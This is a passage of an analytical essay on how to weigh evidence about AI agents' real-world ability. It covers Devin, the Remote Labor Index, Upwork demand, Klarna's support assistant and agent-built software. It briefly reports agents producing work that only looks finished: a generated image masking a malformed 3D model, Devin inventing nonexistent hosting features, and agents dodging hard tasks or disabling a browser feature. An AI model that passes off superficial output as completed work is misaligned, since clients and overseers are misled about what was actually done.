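The praise from early users on Twitter that Devin's defenders cited was also filtered evidence, because Cognition had chosen who got early access. A better defence was that slowness matters little if an agent costs far less than an engineer. That is true when the result is right and easy to check, but here the client would have received something other than what the posting asked for.

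The rebuttal removed most of the video's value as evidence. Cognition had made an impressive video without the success it appeared to show, so a forecaster should have returned to roughly the view they held before seeing it. A slightly lower estimate may be justified, because Cognition had every reason to show its best example, and a company whose agent regularly finished Upwork jobs would probably have had a clearer success to film.

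Cognition published much more useful evidence at the launch. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, Devin resolved 13.86% without help, about three times the share that earlier systems had managed. That percentage covers every problem Devin tried, including the roughly six in seven it failed to resolve.

### Twenty tasks at Answer.AI

Husain, Flath and Whitaker work at Answer.AI, a company that routinely tries out AI tools for programmers. Their team gave Devin 20 real tasks over about a month and recorded the outcome of each. They published the results in January 2025.

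| Kind of task | Attempted | Succeeded | Failed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analysing existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| All | 20 | 3 | 14 | 3 |

The first task was to copy data from Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet. Devin read the documentation, guided the user through Google's menus and finished in about an hour, with only a few minutes of the user's time. In the second success, Whitaker used only his phone to have Devin build a tracker of planetary positions. In the third, Devin researched how to build a chat bot. Its code was not fully correct, but the team found it useful as a sketch.

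The failures were often slow. The team asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service that does not allow this. Devin spent more than a day trying and made up features that Railway lacks. The team marked the result inconclusive because the task was impossible. When asked to collect an author's 25 latest papers from Google Scholar, Devin got stuck on the structure of the web page and stopped. One team member spent several hours trying to get Devin to build a feature, then gave up and wrote it in about 90 minutes. Devin also produced a colour theme that appeared to work until someone changed it and found that all the colours came from the default settings.

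Husain and colleagues found no pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed, and tasks that resembled the early successes failed. All three successes were on work that started from scratch, and none were on the nine tasks that involved existing code. This split is only weak evidence of a pattern, because it would happen by chance about one time in seven if the kind of task made no difference.

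The order of the successes is more informative. The team's first two tasks both succeeded, but only one of the next 18 did. If the three successes had been randomly ordered among the 20 tasks, the chance of the first two both succeeding would have been less than 2%, so the early tasks were probably easier, or the team grew more ambitious. If the team had stopped after two tasks and posted the results, the post would have been accurate but would have shown a success rate of 100% instead of 15%.

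The 20 tasks provide a good deal of evidence about Devin's typical success rate. If the inconclusive tasks count as failures, Devin had three successes and 17 failures. Each success is ten times as probable at a 20% success rate as at 2%, the two rates compared earlier, so three successes multiply the odds by 1,000. Each failure is 0.80/0.98, or about 0.816, times as probable at 20% as at 2%, so 17 failures multiply the odds by 0.816 to the power of 17, or about 0.032. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 32 to 1 in favour of the 20% rate.

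The Upwork video was far weaker evidence on the same question, even taken at face value, because nobody outside Cognition knew how many jobs Devin had attempted before the one on film. By the formula for at least one success among N attempts, 20 attempts would give a ratio of 3 to 1 and 100 attempts only 1.15 to 1. After the rebuttal, even 1.15 to 1 overstated the video's value as evidence.

The ratio of 32 depends on counting the chat bot research as a success, which a stricter grader might not have done. With two successes in 20, the ratio drops to about 2.6 to 1. With three successes and the inconclusive tasks left out, it rises to about 58 to 1. The comparison with a dependable agent is much firmer. Three successes in 20 favour a 20% rate over a 50% rate by about 190 to 1, and stricter grading would raise that ratio. So the test is strong evidence that Devin was unreliable, though it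 leaves some doubt about whether it was a curiosity.

Three people at one company chose these tasks, and Husain thought Devin had struggled partly because the work depended on Answer.AI's internal tools. Teams with more ordinary code may have done better. Still, Cognition's own benchmark figure of 13.86% implies 2.8 successes in 20 tasks, close to the actual result. The match is partly luck, since the tasks were different, but a forecaster who ignored the video and used the benchmark would have been about right.

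### The Remote Labor Index

A test by one software team can't show how AI would do across freelance work in general. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test built from jobs that professionals had already completed. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed it with Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data and evaluations. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and paid them an average of $41 per sample of past work. After several rounds of filtering and some additions from outside Upwork, they had 240 projects, including 3D product models, animated advertisements, floor plans, music and data analysis.

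Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on a project, with a median of 11.5 hours. The average price was $633 and the median was $200.

An AI agent gets the brief and the files and submits its own version. Human graders compare it with the professional's work and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Graders agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. The testers fixed the 240 projects in advance and count every one, so failures still lower the rate when the AI does spectacularly well on one project.

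At the launch in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.

Other accounts of the same result, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), put Fable 5 at 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this figure covers only the 218 of 240 projects that graders had scored when the US government restricted access to the model. A rate of 16.1% matches 35 successes in 218, and it would have been 14.6% if Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects. The 15.8% figure matches 38 successes in 240, so the testers probably finished the remaining projects later and found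 three more successes.

Part of the rise came from better testing. The first agents had a one-hour limit and lacked much of the relevant software, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. By mid-2026 each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its drafts until the first agent fixed the problems. The original 2.5% may therefore have been too low.

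But better testing cannot explain most of the increase. Opus 4.5 scored about 4% even after the testers had extended the time limit and installed more software. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had much the same help as Fable 5 but scored about half as high or lower. Fable 5 did have a larger budget, up to $150 per project against $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

That budget matters for job forecasts. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950, including the cost of the failures, compared with the $633 that professionals charged on average. The actual cost was lower because the testers chose limits that most projects would not reach, but someone would also have to pay a person to tell the successes from the failures.

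### Work that only looks finished

Real successes can be hard to tell from apparent ones. One project called for a floor plan, a furniture layout and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was crude and malformed. Anyone who saw only the picture would have taken the project for a success, and might have posted it online in good faith.

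The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human graders with an AI judge, after tuning the judge until it matched their results on earlier models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the human figure, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, more than twice the human figure. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. This suggests that quick impressions of AI work, whether from software or from people glancing at a video, are a better guide to which model is ahead than to how often any of them succeeds.

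Models did about as well on projects that had taken professionals many hours as on short ones. They couldn't do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a game by playing it, but they finished some digital art and coding in minutes. Answer.AI's team also had trouble predicting what Devin could do. A forecaster who sees an AI complete a 60-hour project therefore can't assume that it could complete ten-hour ones.

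### Is a finished project a finished job?

Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on the index rise, but they don't think a high score would mean AI could take over whole occupations, because the tasks are too self-contained. The agent gets one complete set of instructions, works alone and submits one result. Real clients often don't know exactly what they want, change their minds and send work back. An employee also has to keep track of company policies, messy files and other people's plans. Brand and Burnham expect that if agents reached near-perfect scores, people would shift towards delegating work and checking it, much as programmers have with coding agents.

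This criticism is weaker for freelance work than for office jobs, as they acknowledge, because a freelancer usually arrives with little background and gets a brief. But Devin failed its job because it did not work out that the client wanted instructions, and the index does not test that skill. Its testers made sure that each brief and its files contained enough information to finish the project, and they excluded projects that required human interaction. So 16% probably overstates how well an agent would do with an ordinary client.

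Other choices push the estimate down. The testers left out work that graders could not easily judge in a web browser, such as back-end development, the part of programming that users don't see. This tilts the index towards visual work, on which models are weaker than on text and code. Devin's job would probably not have qualified, and a comparable index of programming jobs would probably show a higher automation rate. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

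However high or low the rate was, it rose about sixfold in roughly nine months, so a figure from July 2026 was probably out of date by the end of the year.

### What happened to demand on Upwork

The automation rate measures what AI can do when someone sets it to work. Upwork's records show how clients behave, and because clients hire there for short, separate jobs, changes in demand show up sooner than they would in ordinary employment.

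Demand for some freelance work fell well before Devin existed. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of job postings from 2021 to 2023. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, postings fell by about 30% for writing and about 21% for software and web development. After image generators arrived, postings for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% relative to manual work. No agent of that period could have done these jobs from start to finish, so clients probably used chatbots and image generators to do small jobs themselves instead of posting them.

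Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They scored each field's exposure to AI based on the share of its tasks whose time a language model could cut by at least half. Photography scored 0.02 and legal translation 0.80. After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed fields fell by about 7.0% relative to fields with no exposure. The gap was 9.6% in the final year of the data, so the effect was still growing more than three years after the release.

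They also found that in exposed fields, a freelancer's education, experience and reviews became less useful for predicting how many contracts they would win, while their hourly rate became slightly more useful. Siddiq and Zhang think clients now expect AI to narrow the differences in quality between freelancers, and so choose more on price.

This study also has survivorship bias, because Siddiq and Zhang collected the profiles in March 2026 and missed anyone who had already closed their account. If AI had driven more translators than photographers off the site, the true fall in demand for exposed fields would be larger than 7.0%.

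Raw counts of postings show steeper falls. The data firm Vollna counted more than 2.2 million Upwork projects posted in 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 categories, according to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Writing fell by 32%, IT and networking by 27% and translation by 20%. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Upwork's managers said early that year that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, a range that includes the median project in the Remote Labor Index, at $200.

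These counts don't separate the effect of AI from other causes of the drop in postings. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* reports that Upwork was also getting fewer new clients because of changes to Google's search. Siddiq and Zhang's comparison removes causes that affected all fields equally, which is one reason their estimate is smaller. It would also remove any effect of AI that was the same in every field. The size of AI's total effect on Upwork is therefore uncertain, although the direction is clear in both kinds of data.

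The company's finances have declined less than the postings. Upwork cut its 2026 revenue forecast from $760–790 million to $730–750 million, or about 5% at the midpoint. It assumed "a heightened pace of AI-related automation" and no improvement in the labour market. Its shares fell roughly 20% in after-hours trading.

AI has also created work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, reported larger budgets for AI-related projects. According to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), fixed-price budgets for AI-related postings were about 52% higher than for other postings in the same line of work and month, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Hourly contracts for AI-related work involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. The larger budgets therefore probably paid mostly for more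 work, not higher hourly pay.

In July, Upwork (2026) had reported that AI was raising the premium on work that depends on judgement and putting pressure on routine work. According to Upwork data reported by 虎嗅网, clients signed 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative work in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while average earnings per contract fell by 13%. OpenAI and Upwork both gain if readers believe that AI creates opportunities for freelancers. The November study describes associations and does not show that AI caused the differences.

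### What the video got wrong and what it anticipated

The March 2024 video was wrong about the job it showed, because Devin did not deliver what the client had requested. It was also a poor guide to other jobs. Ten months later, a team that wanted Devin to work and was excited by its first results got useful work from it about one time in seven, and could not predict which tasks would succeed.

The data suggest that much of the early damage to freelancers came from clients who did small jobs themselves with a chatbot and never posted them. The Devin video misled viewers on this point too, because it showed an agent competing with freelancers for clients. Many viewers concluded that freelancers' work would disappear once agents were good enough to win the contracts. But clients didn't need an agent that could finish a whole project, so demand for writing and translation could fall while the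 best agents were still failing at nearly every project in the Remote Labor Index.

Agents did become able to complete some paid freelance projects to a professional's standard, as the video had suggested. Twenty-eight months after the video's release, Fable 5 did so on about one project in six, without the prompting and correction that a human client would normally give. Anyone who took the rebuttal as proof that agents would not do paid work for many years was wrong too. The developer had shown that one video was misleading, which gave no information about how fast the technology would improve.

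In March 2024, the best clue to how Devin would do on real tasks was its result on SWE-bench. Its 13.86% success rate was low enough that most of its failures in Answer.AI's tests were predictable. The rate was also about three times the previous best, which was a good reason to expect later agents to fail less often.

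## Klarna's claim that AI did the work of 700 agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company best known for "buy now, pay later" loans, was using AI in its own business, whereas Cognition was selling the agent in its video. On 27 February 2024, Klarna announced the first month's results from a customer service assistant that ran on OpenAI's models. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and was doing "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents", according to FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*.

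Klarna also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and resolved their issues in under two minutes instead of 11. The company expected the assistant to add $40 million to its 2024 profit.

The Polymarket trader had posted one win from an unknown number of bets, whereas Klarna reported a total for the whole month. But Klarna was counting conversations, and it did not say in its announcement how many of them the assistant had resolved without a person.

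### How to arrive at 700 agents

A "work of N agents" figure is normally an estimate of the labour that people would have needed to do the same work. The simplest version is

N = C × m / H

where C is the number of conversations in a month, m is the minutes of an agent's time that each would have taken, and H is the minutes an agent works in a month. Klarna's announcement gave C but not m or H. If an agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents handling 2.3 million conversations would spend about 2.9 minutes on each. An estimate of two minutes would have given about 480 agents, and four minutes about 960.

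If each chat had taken a human agent the 11 minutes that Klarna said it used to, the assistant would have done the work of more than 2,600 agents, rather than 700. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, gave one reason for the gap in Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*. Human agents often have several chats open at once, so a customer may wait 11 minutes for a few minutes of an agent's attention. The assistant's chats were probably also easier than average.

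Klarna's other numbers show that the assistant took the quick questions. Siemiatkowski wrote on X that about 3,000 full-time agents normally handled the company's customer service, so the assistant took two thirds of the chats but only 23% of the agents' work. If the agents had done nothing but chat, each remaining chat would have taken six to seven times as much of their time as each chat the assistant took over. The true ratio is probably lower, since some agents presumably answered calls and emails.

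Gergely Orosz, a software engineer, tried the assistant two days after the announcement. In *Klarna’s AI chatbot* (2024), published in his newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, he describes a well-made tool that found the right passage in Klarna's documentation, added details of the customer's order and replied within 20 seconds. He tried for 15 minutes to make it state something false and could not. When he strayed from the topics it covered, it passed him to a human agent. Orosz concluded that it could replace most first-line support, the staff who answer common questions and pass on harder ones.

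Klarna's claim that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents is also hard to interpret, because the assistant handled easier questions. People with a simple problem are easier to please than people with a disputed payment, so an assistant as good as the human agents should have scored higher than they did. Its "on par" score could mean it was somewhat worse on comparable questions. To find out, Klarna would have had to assign similar questions at random to the assistant and the human agents.

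The number is also weak evidence of job losses. Siemiatkowski told CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that Klarna employed no customer service agents and bought the service from outside suppliers. It now needed a little more than 2,000 agents instead of 3,000. The suppliers employed 200,000 people, and he expected them to move the spare agents to other clients. He told Sequoia that, as far as he knew, nobody had lost a job.

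Orosz instead took 700 to mean the agents on duty at any moment, which would make 2,100 jobs over three daily shifts. That roughly matched two thirds of 3,000 and implied a cost of $19,000 per agent per year. Siemiatkowski's account implies 700 jobs at about $57,000 each. Siemiatkowski's account should take precedence because Klarna knew how many agents it was paying for, but a careful reader of the announcement could still be wrong by a factor of three.

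The hardest thing to estimate is what would have happened without the assistant. The $40 million was the difference between Klarna's budget for its suppliers and what it now expected to pay them, and outsiders could not see the budget. Klarna could have automated simple questions years earlier. An engineer who had worked at Citibank told Orosz that around 2008 the bank automated 95% of its phone support requests in two years and closed a 7,000-person call centre. Klarna had also improved its human agents' manuals, which may explain some of the drop in repeat inquiries.

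### The hiring that looked like a reversal

In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that Klarna was recruiting people for customer service again. Siemiatkowski said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising the work and that "what you end up having is lower quality" (Bloomberg, republished in The Star as *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people*, 2025). He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. Many outlets reported that the AI project had failed. Failure stories are also selected for their appeal, and the collapse of a famous success makes an especially good story.

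The article itself described a pilot with two new agents. They worked remotely in what Siemiatkowski called "an Uber type of setup", logging in when they wanted. He hoped to recruit students and people in rural areas, and he wanted this workforce to eventually replace the few thousand human agents at Klarna's suppliers. So the plan was mainly to swap one group of human agents for another, and the assistant would keep its share of the chats.

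Siemiatkowski had also promised a human option before. He told CBS in 2024 that customers should still be able to speak to a person, and he told Sequoia that there was "no chance" of human agents disappearing soon.

Klarna's hiring of two agents is very weak evidence that the assistant had failed, since replacing it would have taken about 700. A company with a working assistant might well run such a pilot to improve its service for harder questions. Siemiatkowski's admission about quality is better evidence, because it was awkward for a company that had advertised its AI savings. But it is unclear how much he was blaming the assistant and how much the cheap outsourced support behind it.

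Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said customers complained that the assistant gave generic answers and could not handle complicated questions. Customer Experience Dive (2025) quotes her calling Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". She also said that Klarna had laid off service representatives with valuable knowledge, which conflicts with Siemiatkowski's statement that the agents worked for suppliers. Fortune (2025) discussed Klarna alongside Air Canada, whose chatbot had made up a refund policy, but noted that engineers who tested Klarna's bot found it limited, not bad.

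Siemiatkowski rejected the headlines within days. He told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the company was giving AI more customer service work. On Klarna's third-quarter earnings call in November 2025, he said the assistant was doing about 853 full-time jobs, up from 700, and saving $60 million. Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay* puts the number of jobs at 800. Siemiatkowski also said on the call that, with small exceptions, Klarna did not think hiring was the right approach at that point.

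The assistant was doing more work, but there is little sign that its share of the work had grown. The number of agents whose work it was said to do rose 22%, from 700 to 853, while Klarna's active consumers increased by about a third between the middle of 2024 and the autumn of 2025. In May 2025 a Klarna spokesperson said that the assistant handled two thirds of inquiries and had cut repeat issues by 25%, the same figures as in February 2024. The spokesperson also cited an 82% improvement in response times, which matches a drop from 11 minutes to two.

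The $60 million is hard to interpret for a similar reason. If it is an annual figure, it is 50% more than the original $40 million. If it is the total since the launch, it is less than the roughly $70 million that the original rate would have produced by then.

In February 2026 Klarna reported that its own headcount had fallen by 49% since the end of 2022. That figure doesn't include the new customer service workforce, and there is little evidence of how large that workforce became. Customer Experience Dive reported in November 2025 only that Klarna had begun hiring for it. A year later Klarna opened a waiting list for a personal assistant that finds and buys products. *From returns to restaurant bookings* (Klarna, 2026) calls it the "Klarna AI-assistant", so a future claim about the assistant's work may concern this product rather than the customer service one.

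### What Klarna's accounts add

Klarna's published accounts combine the cost of customer service with the cost of operations. They also include the chats that people still handle, so they give only a rough measure of what the assistant saved. The annual figures are from the company's filing for its share sale, as reported by Fintech Takes. The quarterly figures are from Klarna's *Second Quarter 2025 Results* (2025) and its third-quarter results.

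| Period | Customer service and operations | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million | |
| 2023 | $240 million | down $47 million |
| 2024, the assistant's first year | $203 million | down $37 million |
| April to June 2025 | $48 million | up $1 million |
| July to September 2025 | $53 million | up $9 million |

Costs fell by $37 million in 2024, close to the promised $40 million. They had also fallen by 16% in 2023, before the launch, and another 16% fall would have brought them to $201 million in 2024, almost exactly where they ended up. Fintech Takes concluded that generative AI had probably contributed less than Klarna suggested. But one earlier fall is a weak basis for a trend. Klarna may already have made the easiest savings, in which case the assistant kept costs falling.

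The 2025 figures are more favourable to the assistant than they look. Between the second quarters of 2024 and 2025, active consumers rose from 85 million to 111 million, so the cost per consumer fell from about 55 cents to 43 cents. Some of the new consumers came from Stocard, an app that Klarna had absorbed, and may seldom need customer service. In the third quarter the year-on-year fall was smaller, from about 51 cents to 46 cents. Klarna could have made a real saving even though its total costs rose, because it measures the saving against what it would otherwise have spent.

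### Why Klarna wanted the story told

When Klarna made its announcement, it had recently been losing money and was reportedly considering going public (Fortune, 2024). A company that can grow without hiring is worth more to investors, and Klarna made AI efficiency a large part of its case to them. In its filing, Klarna credited AI with helping to cut its full-time staff from 5,527 at the end of 2022 to 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to Banking Dive.

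Those staff cuts are easy to confuse with the 700 agents, who were never on Klarna's payroll. Staff numbers also fell by 21% in 2023, before the assistant's global launch, and by 21% again in 2024. Siemiatkowski told CBS that people had wrongly linked the assistant to the roughly 800 layoffs of 2022, which he blamed on a change in investors' mood.

Klarna paused the share sale in April 2025, a month before the Bloomberg interview, and completed it that September at $40 a share. In the main offering, the company sold 5 million shares and existing shareholders sold 29.3 million, according to Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*. The shares they sold were worth about $1.17 billion, so existing shareholders had a lot to gain from a convincing story about AI. Leggett wondered how much of the cost saving was "optics" for the sale.

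Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that owned shares in both Klarna and OpenAI, also helped to spread the story by interviewing Siemiatkowski on its podcast in 2024. Its written summary says that Klarna saved about $40 million a year by "replacing 700 full-time contractors", which presents an estimate of equivalent work as a count of people replaced.

The figures may still be accurate, since Orosz's test and the company's accounts are both consistent with an assistant that answers many simple questions. But Klarna probably would not have announced a disappointing first month, and companies whose chatbots did badly had no reason to publicise them. Siemiatkowski said that chatbots had existed for about ten years and had all been of horrible quality. A forecaster should therefore treat Klarna as one of the better results among many attempts, and expect the typical company to save less.

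### Field studies of AI in customer support

The best-known study of AI's typical effect on customer support predates Klarna's announcement. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond examined 5,179 support agents at a company that gave them an AI assistant, which suggested replies while the agents still conducted the conversations. Because the company introduced the assistant in stages, the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting.

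*An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that access to the assistant raised issues resolved per hour by about 14%. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that newer and less skilled agents gained most, while the most skilled and experienced gained little. Customers' messages became more positive, and fewer agents left their jobs. The researchers think the software passed on the best agents' habits to the others.

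A 14% rise in output per hour means that the same work takes about 12% fewer hours. At Klarna's scale, that would be roughly 370 of 3,000 agents, about half of the 700 it claimed. The comparison is rough, since Klarna's assistant replaced agents on simple chats, while the one in the study helped agents with longer and more technical ones. Even so, by this comparison Klarna's figure looks high but believable. A forecaster relying only on the study would have been wrong by a factor of two at most, while someone who read "two thirds of chats" as two thirds of the jobs would have been wrong by a factor of three.

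*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, suggests that AI assistance can disrupt the way the best agents work. It also points out that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond measured performance mainly by resolutions per hour. That rate can rise while difficult cases get worse answers, which is close to the problem Siemiatkowski described in 2025.

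These studies measure the output of agents who have the software, so they don't show how many support jobs exist across the industry, and neither does Klarna's announcement. Even if the suppliers had dismissed all 700 agents, that would have been 0.35% of their 200,000 workers. Investors concluded much more from the news, and shares in Teleperformance, a big call centre company, fell sharply. To forecast employment in the industry, they needed to know how many other companies would do the same, and how quickly.

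## A web browser and a compiler written by AI agents

Klarna's assistant handled chats that lasted a couple of minutes, and a person could take over when it got stuck. In January 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, reported that it had left hundreds of AI agents writing a web browser for about a week. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, posted on X that the browser "kind of works", and the post got more than 6 million views, according to Goldman's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026).

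Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, described it on 14 January in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. He mainly wanted to learn how to make many agents work together. At first he gave them equal status and let them claim tasks in a shared file, with a lock to stop two agents taking the same one. Agents forgot to release their locks, and 20 of them got about as much done as two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks. Lin then split the agents into planners, who studied the code and created tasks, workers, who carried them out, and a judge, who decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. He reported that with these roles the agents wrote more than a million lines of code in 1,000 files.

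### What outsiders found in the browser

Two days later a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes published *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026). The code did not compile, meaning it could not be turned into a program that runs, and the attempt stopped with 34 errors. The programmer checked the last 100 commits (saved changes to the code) and found none that compiled cleanly. Lin's post showed the browser in a video but did not explain how to build it or name a version that worked. The programmer conceded that Cursor had never said the browser worked.

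Lin explained the errors in the browser, FastRender, a week later in an interview for Willison's *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026). At the peak, about 2,000 agents worked at once, making thousands of commits an hour. Requiring every commit to compile would have slowed them down, so he let small errors in and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. At that pace, 100 commits cover only a few minutes of work, so the check could not show that the browser had never worked. But readers of the post had no way to find a working version.

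Cursor soon added build instructions. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, followed them on 19 January and got a working browser window, as he describes in a post with the same title as Lin's, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from a huge plus sign near the search button. Willison's own site was legible, with a misplaced quotation mark. So Truell's "kind of works" was fair by then. The dispute took five days to settle because the code was public, whereas Tesla's engineer explained how the company had made its self-driving video only after more than six years.

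Lin's phrase "from scratch" is less accurate. The agents used an existing library, Taffy, to arrange the parts of a page and an existing engine, QuickJS, to run JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* (Buntz, 2026) reports that they also used Mozilla's Servo browser engine. Lin told Willison that the agents had picked these components and that he had never specified how much they should write themselves. One agent also switched JavaScript off because the browser's own engine for it was unfinished.

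The line count is a poor measure too. Truell's figure was over 3 million, but Buntz says that total includes other people's code, test files, generated documentation and the agents' notes. Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer quoted in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, pointed out that two established browser projects, Ladybird and Servo, do much more with about a million lines each.

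Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the code 1.3 points out of 5 for maintainability, which puts it among the worst 5% of the systems the firm sees. Changing it would take about four times as long as changing well-built code. The firm sells the tool that produced these scores, but Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain Servo, reached a similar verdict by reading the code, which he called "a tangle of spaghetti". Software Improvement Group also estimated that the code amounts to 110 person-years of work and cost several million dollars in AI use at list prices.

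Annoyed by the publicity, embedding-shapes then built a browser in three days with one agent, OpenAI's Codex. The browser has 20,000 lines of code and is written in the programming language Rust, like the other projects in this section. It uses no outside Rust libraries, but relies on the operating system to draw images and text. Willison's *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026) reports that the browser displayed his site well, apart from one missing picture.

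After this reply, Cursor's browser was no longer evidence that a swarm of agents can do what a single agent cannot, because one engineer with one agent had produced a simple browser in three days. The estimate of 110 person-years is not evidence of that either, because the firm calculated it from the amount of code. The same calculation would give the smaller browser about eight months of work, although both browsers displayed Willison's site with minor faults. An engineer directed the single agent, but nobody could steer Cursor's agents once a run had begun, so their week of progress is still good evidence for the narrower claim that agents can work without human direction.

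Lin told Willison that he never intended the browser to be usable. Later accounts did not always include that qualification. In April, Cursor's chief operating officer, Jordan Topoleski, told a conference audience about a browser built "from scratch" in six days, though he mentioned that it had a lot of bugs.

### Carlini's C compiler

On 5 February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which describes a similar project. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run, and Carlini wanted a C compiler that could compile Linux, the operating system. He set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on it in an endless loop, each picking a new task when it finished the last. They wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. The agents had no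 internet access and used only Rust's standard library.

The compiler could build a working version of Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It also compiled widely used programs such as the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL, and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including one designed to be hard for GCC, the standard free C compiler.

Carlini listed the compiler's faults in the same post. On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts up with a small piece of 16-bit code that must fit in 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version was more than 60 kilobytes, so GCC compiled that part instead. The compiler's own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a runnable program, were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's in the demonstration video. Even with every optimisation on, the compiler produced slower code than GCC does with every optimisation off. It could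 not compile every project, and when Carlini tried hard to fix the faults, new features kept breaking old ones.

Carlini also wrote that most of his own work went into tests. When the agents tried to compile Linux, they all hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's work. He then compiled most of Linux with GCC and a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the result failed, the new compiler had mishandled at least one of those files, so each agent could work on a different bug. This worked only because a correct compiler already existed to compare against, and agents writing a new kind of program would have no such reference.

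Critics stressed these points. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) quotes one who noted that an engineer had to keep redesigning the tests, and others who said the models had already seen such code in training. The objection about training is reasonable, since C compilers are among the best-documented programs. Steve Sinofsky, formerly of Microsoft, objected to comparing the agents' two weeks with GCC's 37 years, because GCC already handled the whole language in 1987 and spent the rest of the time growing with it.

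Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was nonetheless generally impressed, according to Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026).

Carlini had published the main faults himself, so they spread with the story. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) warned of "key caveats" in its first paragraph. But his list was incomplete. Users soon reported that without extra setup, the compiler failed on "hello world", a very simple program.

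Carlini had given the same task to every model in the Claude 4 series. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 made one that passed large test suites but could not compile any real large project, and Opus 4.6 made one that compiled Linux. The earlier models' results are the most useful part for a forecaster, because a series of results on one task, including the poor ones, shows the pace of change much better than a single spectacular result.

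### The case for open-world evaluations

Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and 15 colleagues discuss both projects in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They argue that forecasters need open-world evaluations like these because benchmarks can overstate or understate AI capabilities.

Benchmarks can overstate ability because their tasks need a precise specification and automatic scoring. Developers need the same two things to train a model on a task, so models improve fastest at tasks that resemble benchmarks. Benchmarks also leave out many of the complications of real work. For example, many AI solutions to problems on SWE-bench, the benchmark on which Cognition reported Devin's score, pass the tests but would not satisfy the software's maintainers.

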